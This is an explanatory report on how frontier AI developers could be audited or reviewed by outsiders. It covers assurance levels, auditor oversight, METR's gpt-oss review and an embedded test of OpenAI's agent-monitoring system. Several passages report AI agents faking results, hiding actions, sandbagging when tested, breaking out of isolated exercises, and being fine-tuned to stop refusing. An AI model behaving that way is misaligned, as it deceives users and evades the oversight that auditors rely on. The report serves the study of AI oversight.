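Developers run many models at once, so a good result for the flagship product is weak evidence about an internal research model with fewer restrictions. Engineers can also change how a model behaves without retraining it, by giving it new tools or loosening a filter, and then the version in use is no longer the one the auditors tested. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when other software chains many of its actions together. A company might guard its public product well but leave the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, open to theft. A thief could then run the model without the safeguards the auditors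 had approved.

For these reasons the co-authors want auditors to examine models, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware records might reveal a large training run that nobody had mentioned. Auditors who studied governance would learn who approves a release, who wrote the safety documents and what pressure those people were under, which would help them decide how far to trust the documents. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. According to the co-authors' comparison, neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law covers these social harms.

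METR tried something closer to this in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR assessed the risk of misalignment in AI agents used inside the companies. The access addressed the problem of outsiders not seeing internal models. But the assessment window was one month and the pilot covered one kind of risk, so it fell far short of an audit of the four companies.

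### Four levels of assurance

Examining everything at every developer would be slow and expensive. The four AI Assurance Levels let auditors examine less, provided they tell readers what they took on trust. The costs below are the co-authors' rough estimates.

| Level | Scope | Duration | Typical access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One AI system and the decisions about it | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, its chain of thought and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
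| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems, plus company practices | Months at least | Part of the model's inner workings, unredacted safety arguments, samples of training logs and staff interviews | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | In principle, everything the company does | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year |
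| AAL-4, very high | Everything, including activity the company might be hiding | Continuous | As for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, make a limited attempt to defeat the safeguards, and interview a few key staff. They accept most of the company's statements at face value. A reader can conclude that the auditors found no glaring problem with that system at that time. They might report, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The model might still have abilities that take more skill to draw out, and the company might have other models it never mentioned. Brundage and co-authors count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. They concede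 that some other professions would not call work at this level an audit.

At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, compare its release decisions with its policies, and look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. They also check that the model they tested is the one customers are using. A reader can conclude that the company did what it said in the areas examined, such as following its own rules for approving a release. Auditors still assume that those areas are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The paper equates this level with what accountants call reasonable assurance.

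AAL-3 auditors may examine any system, process or decision, and they follow major decisions as the company makes them. They could compare records of computing power with the company's declared training runs and so tell readers that no undisclosed run had exceeded an agreed size. Readers would still have to trust that the monitoring worked and that at least one auditor was honest and competent. A reader who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on such an audit when the stakes were very high.

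AAL-4 is meant to let a reader conclude that a company has complied, even if it wanted to cheat and had plenty of resources. Several independently chosen teams check the company, inspect its buildings at short notice, and take samples of its hardware apart to look for tampering. Whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting computing power that the company did not declare. The reader must still trust that nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks or broken well-studied cryptography. This "treaty-grade" assurance is intended for agreements between the United States and China.

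In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year, given some investment in methods and in protecting trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they were uncertain about both and said AAL-4 was not yet feasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

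Access, at least, has since advanced faster than that timetable. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October that six METR staff had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The co-authors had suggested embedding auditors in this way as a low-technology route to the higher levels. The arrangement isn't yet an AAL-3 audit, which also requires, over several years, full access to the models and the authority to examine anything.

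Supporters of the accountability view complain that outsiders have to take developers at their word, but auditors at the scale's two most achievable levels would also have to trust the developer not to deceive them. AAL-2 would still be an improvement, because it should catch carelessness and selective reporting, which are probably more common than fraud. In one small example, METR found a miscounted survey answer through its correspondence with Anthropic.

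### When a conclusion should lapse

An AI developer can change its product the day after an audit ends, whereas a financial audit covers a year that is already over. Brundage and co-authors therefore want each audit conclusion to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changes materially, the certification would be downgraded or flagged until someone reviewed it. Companies would warn auditors of planned changes, and some conclusions could also expire on a fixed date.

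Auditors would look at different things on different schedules. They might assess governance and safety culture once or twice a year, since these change slowly. A big training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor things that can change within hours, such as how the public version of a model responds, and alert the auditors when any of these went outside the certified limits.

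It is hard to decide which changes are material. Accountants can set a threshold in money, but nobody has agreed how large a gain in capability should cancel an AI audit. If the threshold is too low, routine updates will keep suspending certifications and people will learn to ignore the suspensions. If it is too high, a developer can make a series of small changes that add up to a different product. The proposal doesn't settle this, though expiry dates would at least limit how long an outdated conclusion remains in force.

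### The report and its readers

The audit report would begin by stating which risks the auditors examined and any they left out. They would have to explain each omission, whether they ran short of resources or the company denied them access. If a company refused access without good reason, auditors should infer that the missing information would have reflected badly on it.

The report would then state the assurance level and the conclusions, with any reservations. The auditors would explain their reasoning for every conclusion in enough detail that another auditor with the unredacted report and the same access could repeat the key steps. They would also recommend how to fix any problems and document their analysis, except where doing so would expose secrets or spoil a test for future use. The company could correct factual errors in the draft and respond to preliminary conclusions, and the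 auditors would record its objections so that readers could see how they had been dealt with.

The board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. Other employees and relevant government bodies could read a lightly redacted version. The public would get a standardised summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. If the company wrote a summary itself, the auditor would attest that it was fair.

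The public version leaves out the reasoning, which is a considerable loss. A standardised summary of METR's May 2026 review might have reported that METR agreed with Anthropic but left out its criticisms of the argument. Under the proposal, most readers would have to trust the auditor's judgement instead of the developer's account of its own safety.

### Who would audit the auditors

In American finance, that trust rests partly on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created this nonprofit after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It sets standards for auditors of public companies, registers and inspects the audit firms, and disciplines them for misconduct.

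Brundage and co-authors want a similar body for AI. It would accredit auditors and inspect their work, perhaps by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. For serious violations, it could impose fines, withdraw accreditation or refer the case for enforcement. Government would approve its standards, but it would be a nonprofit, so it could pay more than a government agency and compete for technical staff. To make capture less likely, its board would include many people from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments might appoint members. It could also run a public website showing each developer's policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions.

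*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that a standing board should keep updating audit standards as the technology changes, because otherwise audits could turn into "safety washing", in which a company uses an audit mainly to look safe. The existing standards are modest. AVERI staff helped write AEF-1, the disclosure standard for evaluators, and Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" that needs a more detailed "gold standard" to follow it.

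A rival plan would have an official body examine the models itself. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded organisation under federal oversight, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes a board of independent technical experts who would review the models using test protocols developed with government agencies and national laboratories. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of release in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Such a body could stop a dangerous release, which an overseer of auditors could not do directly. But a review that starts with a model awaiting release would miss much of what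 the proposed audits would cover, including models the company never releases and the security of its model weights.

The PCAOB's own future is also unsettled. An attempt in Congress to dismantle it failed in 2025, and Thomson Reuters' *Former PCAOB Board Member Calls for Sweeping Reforms to Audit Regulator* describes a proposal to fold it into the Securities and Exchange Commission within three years. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Must Evolve or Risk Becoming Obsolete, Chair Warns* (2026) reports that the board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, warned in June that it could become obsolete unless it modernises. An overseer like the PCAOB can also expose poor audits without being able to prevent them. Brundage and co-authors acknowledge that its inspectors keep finding auditors who tick boxes and risk missing deeper problems.

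Penalties may not prevent them either. Scholl points out in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the accountants for FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000, and that governments avoid destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. There would be even fewer frontier AI auditors at first, so a threat to withdraw accreditation might not be credible for some years.

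California has begun on a smaller scale. In September its governor signed a law setting standards for independent verification organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that he also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should define what counts as an adequate AI audit.

### Missing criteria and unreliable tests

The co-authors admit that no accepted criteria for frontier AI are detailed enough to audit against. They would draw criteria first from existing laws, international standards, good industry practice and the company's own commitments, then have experts fill the gaps. The broad goals would stay fixed while the detailed practices changed with the technology.

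This works for a claim such as "we ran this test before release", which an auditor can check today. It helps much less with a claim that a risk is acceptably low. According to the paper, current laws generally require a developer to have a safety policy but leave much of its content open. A company with an undemanding policy could therefore earn a clean opinion by following it. Until better criteria exist, auditors can do their first job, verifying claims, far more convincingly than their second.

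Even with good criteria, the tests might be poor evidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative beyond the settings in which researchers test a model. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the problem gets worse as researchers move from single models to groups of agents, because more things can affect the outcome. But Mallen also said there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals, and Conrad Stosz of Transluce said evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence on safety.

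Supporters of audits can answer this objection better by pointing to the other evidence auditors would use than by defending the tests. Auditors could read incident reports, interview staff, and compare a company's decisions with what its policy required. They could find that managers overruled the safety team, for example, even if the tests predict behaviour poorly. The objection still largely applies to a finding that the next model will behave well, because that finding depends on the tests' predictive power.

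Models that recognise tests pose a harder problem. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that think they are unobserved. The proposed remedy is to give auditors deeper access. At AAL-2 and above, they could look inside a model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, and continuous monitoring would show how it behaves in ordinary work.

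That is more promising than running the same tests for longer, but the techniques are immature. In January the co-authors thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could scheme and plan well enough to undermine an audit, and they expected auditors to need much stronger methods after that. Those months have passed, and an AAL-1 audit offers little protection against a model that hides its behaviour well. An auditor who relied mainly on tests should state in the report that the conclusion assumes the model did not behave differently because it was being tested.

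### What readers may take from a clean opinion

Financial auditors have struggled for decades with the "expectation gap". Much of the public believes a clean audit rules out fraud, but the auditor promises only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement. When a company collapses after a clean audit, people feel the auditors deceived them, even if the auditors followed every rule.

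The gap could be wider for AI, since few readers know what a model test involves. Scholl fears a false sense of safety and cites the credit rating agencies, which gave their top rating to packages of loans that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Scholl is criticising a different proposal, in which developers choose among competing verification organisations licensed by the government, and much of the argument concerns who pays. But readers could also trust a label too much under AVERI's plan.

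Brundage and co-authors rely on the assurance levels to prevent this, because each report would state its level and which assumptions were left untested. Regulators and insurers will probably read that information, but a developer's customers may see only "independently audited" in an announcement. Brundage and co-authors also make the problem harder by calling AAL-1 an audit, since auditors at that level largely take the company at its word. It would have been safer to call it a review.

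### Too few auditors

When Anthropic let six METR staff in, it compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the comparison weakened the company's case, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. The METR team would have to keep up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports while designing its own tests, and some of the material would go unread. Krell had seen auditors of large computer networks find real faults in the parts they had time to reach, but he called the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He still preferred the arrangement to having nobody inside, but called it a pilot.

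More people would help, but there aren't many to hire. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes verification organisations, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Brundage and co-authors estimate that probably only a few hundred people work full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation at specialised nonprofits and government-backed institutes. They want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit and subcontract parts of it, with software doing the routine monitoring. Brundage told Kahn that "dream teams" might combine people from an accounting firm, a company that tests computer security, an AI safety nonprofit and a university. Brundage and co-authors also suggest training academic researchers, who already have many of the technical skills.

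Financial auditors don't read every invoice, and a small team can likewise support a sound conclusion if it samples well and tells readers what it covered. Six people could reasonably report on one risk or one release decision. But the co-authors want a judgement on the whole company, and Krell's objection seems right for a judgement that broad.

An audit can also reach the correct conclusion and change nothing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, argues that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) asks whether Congress will pair audits with mandatory fixes when models fail. The co-authors agree that audits need consequences. They propose that governments require audits before buying AI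 for uses such as health and defence, and that developers selling to government carry explicit insurance for AI risks. They also favour either requiring audits by law or creating strong incentives for them, because some developers don't sell to governments or large businesses and so have no such customers to lose.

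## The case for reports that help developers learn

Some people value external assessments mainly for what developers can learn from them. They point out that customers, insurers and courts can pressure a developer, but only its own staff can retrain its model or repair a faulty safeguard. To fix a fault, an engineer needs to know how the assessor triggered it, in which version of the model and with which settings. A public verdict leaves out most of these details, often for good reason, since they could also help an attacker.

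The argument is stronger while testing methods are immature. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute criticised many of the tests researchers use to detect scheming because they often relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses or control conditions. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute compared them to ape studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much into anecdotes about chimps using sign language. The public learns little from a pass or fail on such a weak test, but an explanation of the weakness can help someone build a better one. METR's three time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were nearly useless as a verdict, but its descriptions of how the model cheated gave developers something specific to look for.

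Anthropic learned in 2026 that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking exercises meant to be isolated from it, and had gained access to other organisations' systems. It wrote in September that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. An outside auditor who relied on the same tests could have issued a clean opinion in good faith.

Staff may also be more candid in a private review, where they can admit that they don't trust a test or never finished a safeguard. If they expect their remarks to end up in a public verdict, they have a reason to be guarded. This argument is plausible, but it rests more on intuition than on evidence from AI companies.

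### What developers say they want from assessors

The closest thing to an official statement of this view is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. It describes how the Forum's members use outside assessors to confirm their own work, make the evidence more robust by applying different methods, or supply skills their staff lack.

| Function | Type of assessment | What the assessor does | Main weakness |
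|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Replication testing | Reruns the developer's important tests | Needs a near-identical model and full documentation |
| Confirmation | Methodology review | Judges whether the tests measure what they are supposed to | Misses errors that appear only when someone runs the tests |
| Confirmation | Holistic review | Follows the reasoning from test results to the safety conclusion | Relies on documents, which may not match how the system works in practice |
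| Robustness | Open-ended assessment | Tests the model with methods of its own choosing | Quality varies between assessors |
| Robustness | Adversarial testing | Tries to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would | Depends on the tester's skill and creativity |
| Supplementation | Specialist help | Designs tests in fields the developer doesn't know well | Does little to check the developer's claims |

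METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports would count as holistic reviews on this list.

The Forum says its report does not cover broader AI auditing practices or assessments of regulatory compliance. But a confirmatory assessor examines whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusions, which is also most of what an auditor does. The two differ in who reads the result. In the accountants' terms, a confirmatory assessment that stays inside the company has no intended users apart from the responsible party, which is the developer.

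Much of the Forum's reasoning fits the learning view. It calls the field "relatively nascent", with few qualified assessors and no technical standards that would make their results comparable. It concludes that outsiders can complement but not replace the work of a developer's internal teams, because those teams know their systems deeply. It says good assessments produce recommendations that a developer can act on. The Forum thinks methodology reviews are most valuable early, while the developer can still change the tests, and that holistic reviews work best when reviewers and developers go back and forth over the difficult points.

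The Forum speaks for the companies under assessment, and this probably influenced what it left out. It lists rigour, relevant expertise, appropriate access and security as principles for every assessment, but not publication. It also wants developers to give assessors only the minimum information necessary. That protects trade secrets, but it limits what developers can learn from outsiders, because an assessor who sees only what the developer thought necessary is less likely to find a problem the developer hadn't thought of.

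### A methodology review: gpt-oss

In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it and train it further. OpenAI wouldn't be able to take the model back once people had copies. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) explains that testing only the released version would miss an important danger, because a determined attacker could fine-tune the model to stop refusing harmful requests or to get better at causing harm. OpenAI's researchers therefore fine-tuned it for harm themselves to see how dangerous it could become.

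OpenAI asked METR and other outside reviewers to criticise this method before the release, and METR published its account in October (METR, 2025). The reviewers were to help OpenAI find out whether an attacker could raise the model to the "High" capability threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, for either biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, an existing OpenAI model that the researchers had fine-tuned in this way. They then met the researchers to ask questions.

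OpenAI kept the scope narrow. It would consider only recommendations that dealt with drawing out dangerous capabilities or adding tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could get. METR did not assess the model as a whole or whether OpenAI should release it.

METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as high-urgency. OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine, and it gave METR its reasons for declining the other eight. METR's own count of adopted recommendations is slightly lower.

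| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented | High-urgency, made | High-urgency, implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out capabilities | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

The discrepancy may come from the sixth high-urgency item, which METR classed as partially addressed. Either way, OpenAI concentrated on what METR considered urgent. By METR's count, it implemented five of the six high-urgency recommendations but only three of the other 11.

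Some of the changes were technical improvements that a public verdict would be unlikely to prompt. OpenAI's o3 model had beaten the expert baseline on all of the company's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, which measures whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions. A later model's score on ProtocolQA could therefore decide whether OpenAI classed that model as High. METR asked for more checks on the test. An earlier version turned out to have overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. METR also wanted the fine-tuning data to resemble the test more closely, so OpenAI added laboratory protocols with errors inserted by o3.

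METR also asked OpenAI to separate the questions the model refused from those it couldn't answer. Both count as failures in a simple score, but an attacker can train away a refusal much more easily than a lack of knowledge. OpenAI published results for a version of the model that it had trained only to stop refusing.

OpenAI only partially addressed one item, a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. It answered that it decides this through a "holistic process", in which it considers test results, threat models, safeguards and other factors. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks. It did not share the thresholds, its reasons for choosing them or how it had registered them.

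OpenAI learned the most from this review, and early enough to improve its experiments. It then reported in the model card that its internal Safety Advisory Group had examined the improved tests and concluded that even robust fine-tuning did not bring the model up to High. OpenAI also published its method, so anyone else planning to release an open-weight model can copy the fine-tuning procedure and avoid the same problems with ProtocolQA.

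The public learned less. Readers can see which urgent recommendations METR made and how OpenAI responded, but they don't know what test result would have led OpenAI to class the model as High. METR had to remove a passage about these criteria because it compared the published paper with an earlier draft, and OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. METR says the review process did not change its conclusions, and it disclosed the removal, so readers at least know that the comparison existed.

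### An embedded exercise: three weeks at OpenAI

In a methodology review, outsiders depend on the documents they receive. METR and Redwood Research tried a format that let them investigate directly. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents for misaligned behaviour. METR had run a similar exercise at Anthropic, where one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the company's monitoring and security systems, according to a summary METR published in March.

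At OpenAI, the researchers could use internal code and documentation and speak to some of the technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities.

OpenAI received a 61-page internal report. The public got a broad summary in October, about ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose whether it had done so. OpenAI told the assessors that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The assessors examined the system only as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already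 expanding it while they worked.

This exercise is probably the best example of what a private report can do. Instructions for evading a monitoring system should not be published, but OpenAI's engineers needed them in detail. Access to staff also helps assessors find things that nobody would have written down. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said of interviewing employees that they "help you find your blind spots", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

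Other developers learn less than they could from a broad summary. Some of their own monitoring systems may have similar flaws, but they would have to guess at most of the specifics. Assessors may still use what they learned at one company when they review another. A METR researcher who has seen one company's monitoring fail has a better idea of where to look at the next, even if confidentiality rules out naming the earlier case. But other developers benefit from that experience only if they let the same assessors in.

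The public learned that the system had flaws and that OpenAI says it fixed the ones that mattered in production. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports the assessors saying that the pilot was not intended to provide full public transparency. It was partly meant to test the format and find out what deep access for outsiders could look like. METR and Redwood said that future evaluations should be more transparent.

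### An incident investigation: METR's proposal

Every item on the Frontier Model Forum's list starts with a planned assessment. On 28 July 2026, METR proposed a format that starts with an incident instead. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

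The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal and notes that such incidents aren't rare. METR's Frontier Risk Report had documented 44 cases in which AI agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by faking results or hiding what they had done.

When an agent does something harmful, it is often hard to tell whether it misunderstood its instructions or knowingly broke them. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone doesn't establish misalignment, and that researchers who looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. People can also settle on a benign explanation too soon. In July 2026 Anthropic attributed its own cyber incidents to a badly configured test environment and a model that mistook the real internet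 for a simulation. Its later analysis found that Claude had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. The company admits, in a passage quoted in noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. The two diagnoses require different fixes, since configuring the test environment correctly would not make the model less reckless.

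METR wants investigators to answer two groups of questions. One group covers what happened in the incident, including which models were involved, under what conditions, which safeguards were active, and how the agent's reasoning developed. It also covers whether the agent tried to deceive anyone, whether several copies of a model colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances.

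METR's other group of questions concerns causes, and is about reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs that reinforced it. They would also ask whether it appeared suddenly and whether the developer's planned fix would reliably address the cause.

Nobody could answer these questions from public information. METR says investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need interviews with staff and either complete transcripts or a way to reconstruct the incident. Permission to search the training data with automated classifiers could let them see how often similar behaviour had occurred during training. For the most thorough inquiries, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers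 leave out part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* makes a similar case for access and considers a wider range of causes. The cause of an incident might lie in the system, for example in dangerous training data. It might lie in the context, as when someone hides instructions in material the agent reads (a prompt injection). Or it might be cognitive, as when the agent misunderstands a request. To tell these apart, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools the agent used. Reports based on public data usually lack the agent's chain of thought, which could show how a prompt injection succeeded.

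A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also suggests narrower initial inquiries that could give the public and other interested parties the basic facts sooner. This seems sensible, provided investigators mark early explanations as provisional. Anthropic's July diagnosis was wrong about the cause, but an early report could have described what the models did without explaining why.

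Other developers can probably learn the most from incident investigations. METR found incidents at all the major companies, and a training method that rewards one company's models for reckless persistence could do the same elsewhere. The useful lesson may also be safe to publish. After its incidents, Anthropic added a test that gives the model a misconfigured hacking exercise with no solution within the permitted limits. A competitor could build its own version from that description without any of Anthropic's transcripts.

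Even with full access, a developer may not always learn the cause of an incident. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for its incidents. It found that biased reasoning had become less common across its released models over time, and it suspects that changes to its training environments were responsible. That finding is useful, but it doesn't fully answer METR's question about whether a fix addresses the cause. For the public, the basic facts may be the most valuable part of an inquiry, because people can judge how serious an incident was before anyone has explained it.

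### How would outsiders know that anything was fixed?

The main objection to private learning is that outsiders can't tell whether any learning took place. They can't see whether a developer fixed every fault in a confidential report or fixed the easy ones and disputed the rest. After the embedded exercise, the public had only OpenAI's statement that it had patched the vulnerabilities, which the assessors could not confirm.

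A developer can also limit what it has to learn. Under OpenAI's rules for the gpt-oss review, a recommendation that needed 15 business days was out of scope, however important. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* complains more broadly that companies under examination still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public. When OpenAI and its assessors described their November 2026 agreements as collaborations, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) took the word as a sign that the work wasn't independent.

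Supporters of private reports can reply that an assessor can publish the follow-up without the sensitive details. METR did much of this for gpt-oss, in a table and text that would not help anyone build a weapon. The table gives the number of recommendations, their urgency and how many OpenAI implemented, and the text describes OpenAI's response to each of the six urgent ones.

The same approach would work for an exercise like the one at OpenAI. METR and Redwood could retest each vulnerability after the developer reported a fix, then publish how many vulnerabilities they had found, how severe they were and how many still worked. This would take more of their time, and the developer would have to give them access again, but they wouldn't have to describe any attacks. The pilot gave the assessors much deeper access than METR had for gpt-oss, yet the public learned less about the follow-up.

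A count of implemented recommendations can mislead. METR had asked for graphs showing how results on the biology and cyber tests changed as the model used more computing power to answer. OpenAI supplied them for one test, and METR counted the recommendation as implemented. Another assessor might have called it partly implemented. A developer could also adopt many trivial suggestions and refuse the one that would delay a release. Urgency ratings make this easier to notice, especially if the assessor assigns them before learning which recommendations the developer will accept. It also matters that the assessor does the counting, since even in this fairly cooperative case OpenAI's total was one higher than METR's.

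This reply answers the objection about repairs fairly well, but outsiders may also want to know whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI could have implemented all 16 of METR's other recommendations and outsiders still couldn't judge this, because it only partially addressed the recommendation about where the danger threshold lies. They would need to see the threshold itself, or at least have an independent reviewer who had seen it and could say publicly whether it was reasonable.

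## The case for checking compliance with set rules

If OpenAI had published the threshold at which it would class gpt-oss as dangerous, outsiders could have debated whether that threshold was right. They could also have asked the simpler question of whether the company kept to it. Some people think outside examiners should mostly do this kind of compliance check.

Whether a developer followed a set rule is usually a question with a definite answer. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 while finding significant issues with the reasoning, and another careful reviewer might have rejected both. Two reviewers are much less likely to disagree about whether a developer finished its biology tests before the release date. Another examiner can repeat the check a year later and compare the results. A regulator can also fine a company more easily for breaking a rule than for making a weak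 argument.

### Reviews of a developer's own framework

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed version of this view in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They propose that a developer voluntarily hire an independent party to check whether the developer is following its own framework. Twelve companies had published frameworks by May 2025, but outsiders, board members and employees on unrelated projects often couldn't tell whether the companies were following them. Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to commissioning such reviews.

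The co-authors expect a review to improve compliance simply because staff know it is coming. Studies of audits in other fields found that employees perform better when they anticipate one, and that some tell auditors about problems they had kept from senior management. None of this evidence comes from AI companies, but the effect on staff seems likely to carry over. Proof that one developer is keeping its promises could also reduce the pressure on rivals to drop theirs, because some frameworks define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released.

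Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review from an adequacy review, in which reviewers judge whether the framework would keep risks acceptably low if the company followed it. They deal only with compliance, which makes the reviewer's task manageable because nobody has to settle how dangerous a model is. But a good result therefore can't show that the model is safe.

Even the narrower task of checking compliance is difficult, because companies didn't write their frameworks with a reviewer in mind. Anthropic's framework said in 2025 that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions, so it would comply whether or not it consulted anyone. OpenAI's first framework described its risk thresholds as "speculative". One proposal is for companies to replace such wording with if-then commitments, which state what will trigger an action and what the action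 will be.

A reviewer can grade each commitment as the company wrote it, but vague commitments then get vague grades. The co-authors prefer to translate the framework into controls, which are specific, observable policies, processes or technical measures. In one of their examples, the objective is that a safety case (the developer's argument that a model is safe enough) stays accurate after release. The controls include assigning two named people to monitor the safety case, giving on-call engineers a procedure for escalating incidents, reviewing the threats every quarter, and meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls for each objective and notes any that the company hasn't implemented.

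A reviewer could instead grade the maturity of each process on a five-level scale. A company that has promised to forecast when its models will become dangerous would be at the lowest level if it did little or no forecasting. At the third level, which is often the target, it would forecast consistently and its managers would use the results. At the top level, its forecasters would match the best in the world. Homewood and colleagues think a compliance review doesn't need to go this far, since compliance requires only one level.

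Controls give definite answers, but they make the check less directly about what people care about. A company could hold every quarterly meeting while its safety case went badly out of date, and an auditor who tested only for the meetings would miss this. A good list therefore needs some controls on results, such as a requirement to revise the safety case within a set time after an incident contradicts it.

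The paper offers three packages, which a company can mix.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm with an evaluator such as METR | A Big Four firm with specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | High-level material such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also process documents and staff interviews | Also operational messages, system logs and technical access to models |
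| Method | Grade the framework as written | Test a short list of controls | Test a detailed list of controls |
| What outsiders receive | An announcement that the review took place | The overall result for the public, and a summary for customers, industry bodies and government | A summary for the public, and detailed results for the other groups |
| Response to failure | No delay to any work | Delay certain actions until the company complies in a few key areas | The same, with more key areas |
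| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues pair accountants with evaluators because the Big Four accounting firms know how to run a compliance review and protect secrets but have little experience of frontier AI, while evaluators know the models but had never done a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues thought leading developers could manage either of the two lighter packages for a first review.

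Outsiders would learn almost nothing from the minimalist package. A company could fail the review, release its model on schedule and truthfully announce that an independent firm had reviewed its compliance. The middle package is the least demanding one that lets the public learn the result. Even under that package, the company could decide which findings to accept before any of them delayed its work.

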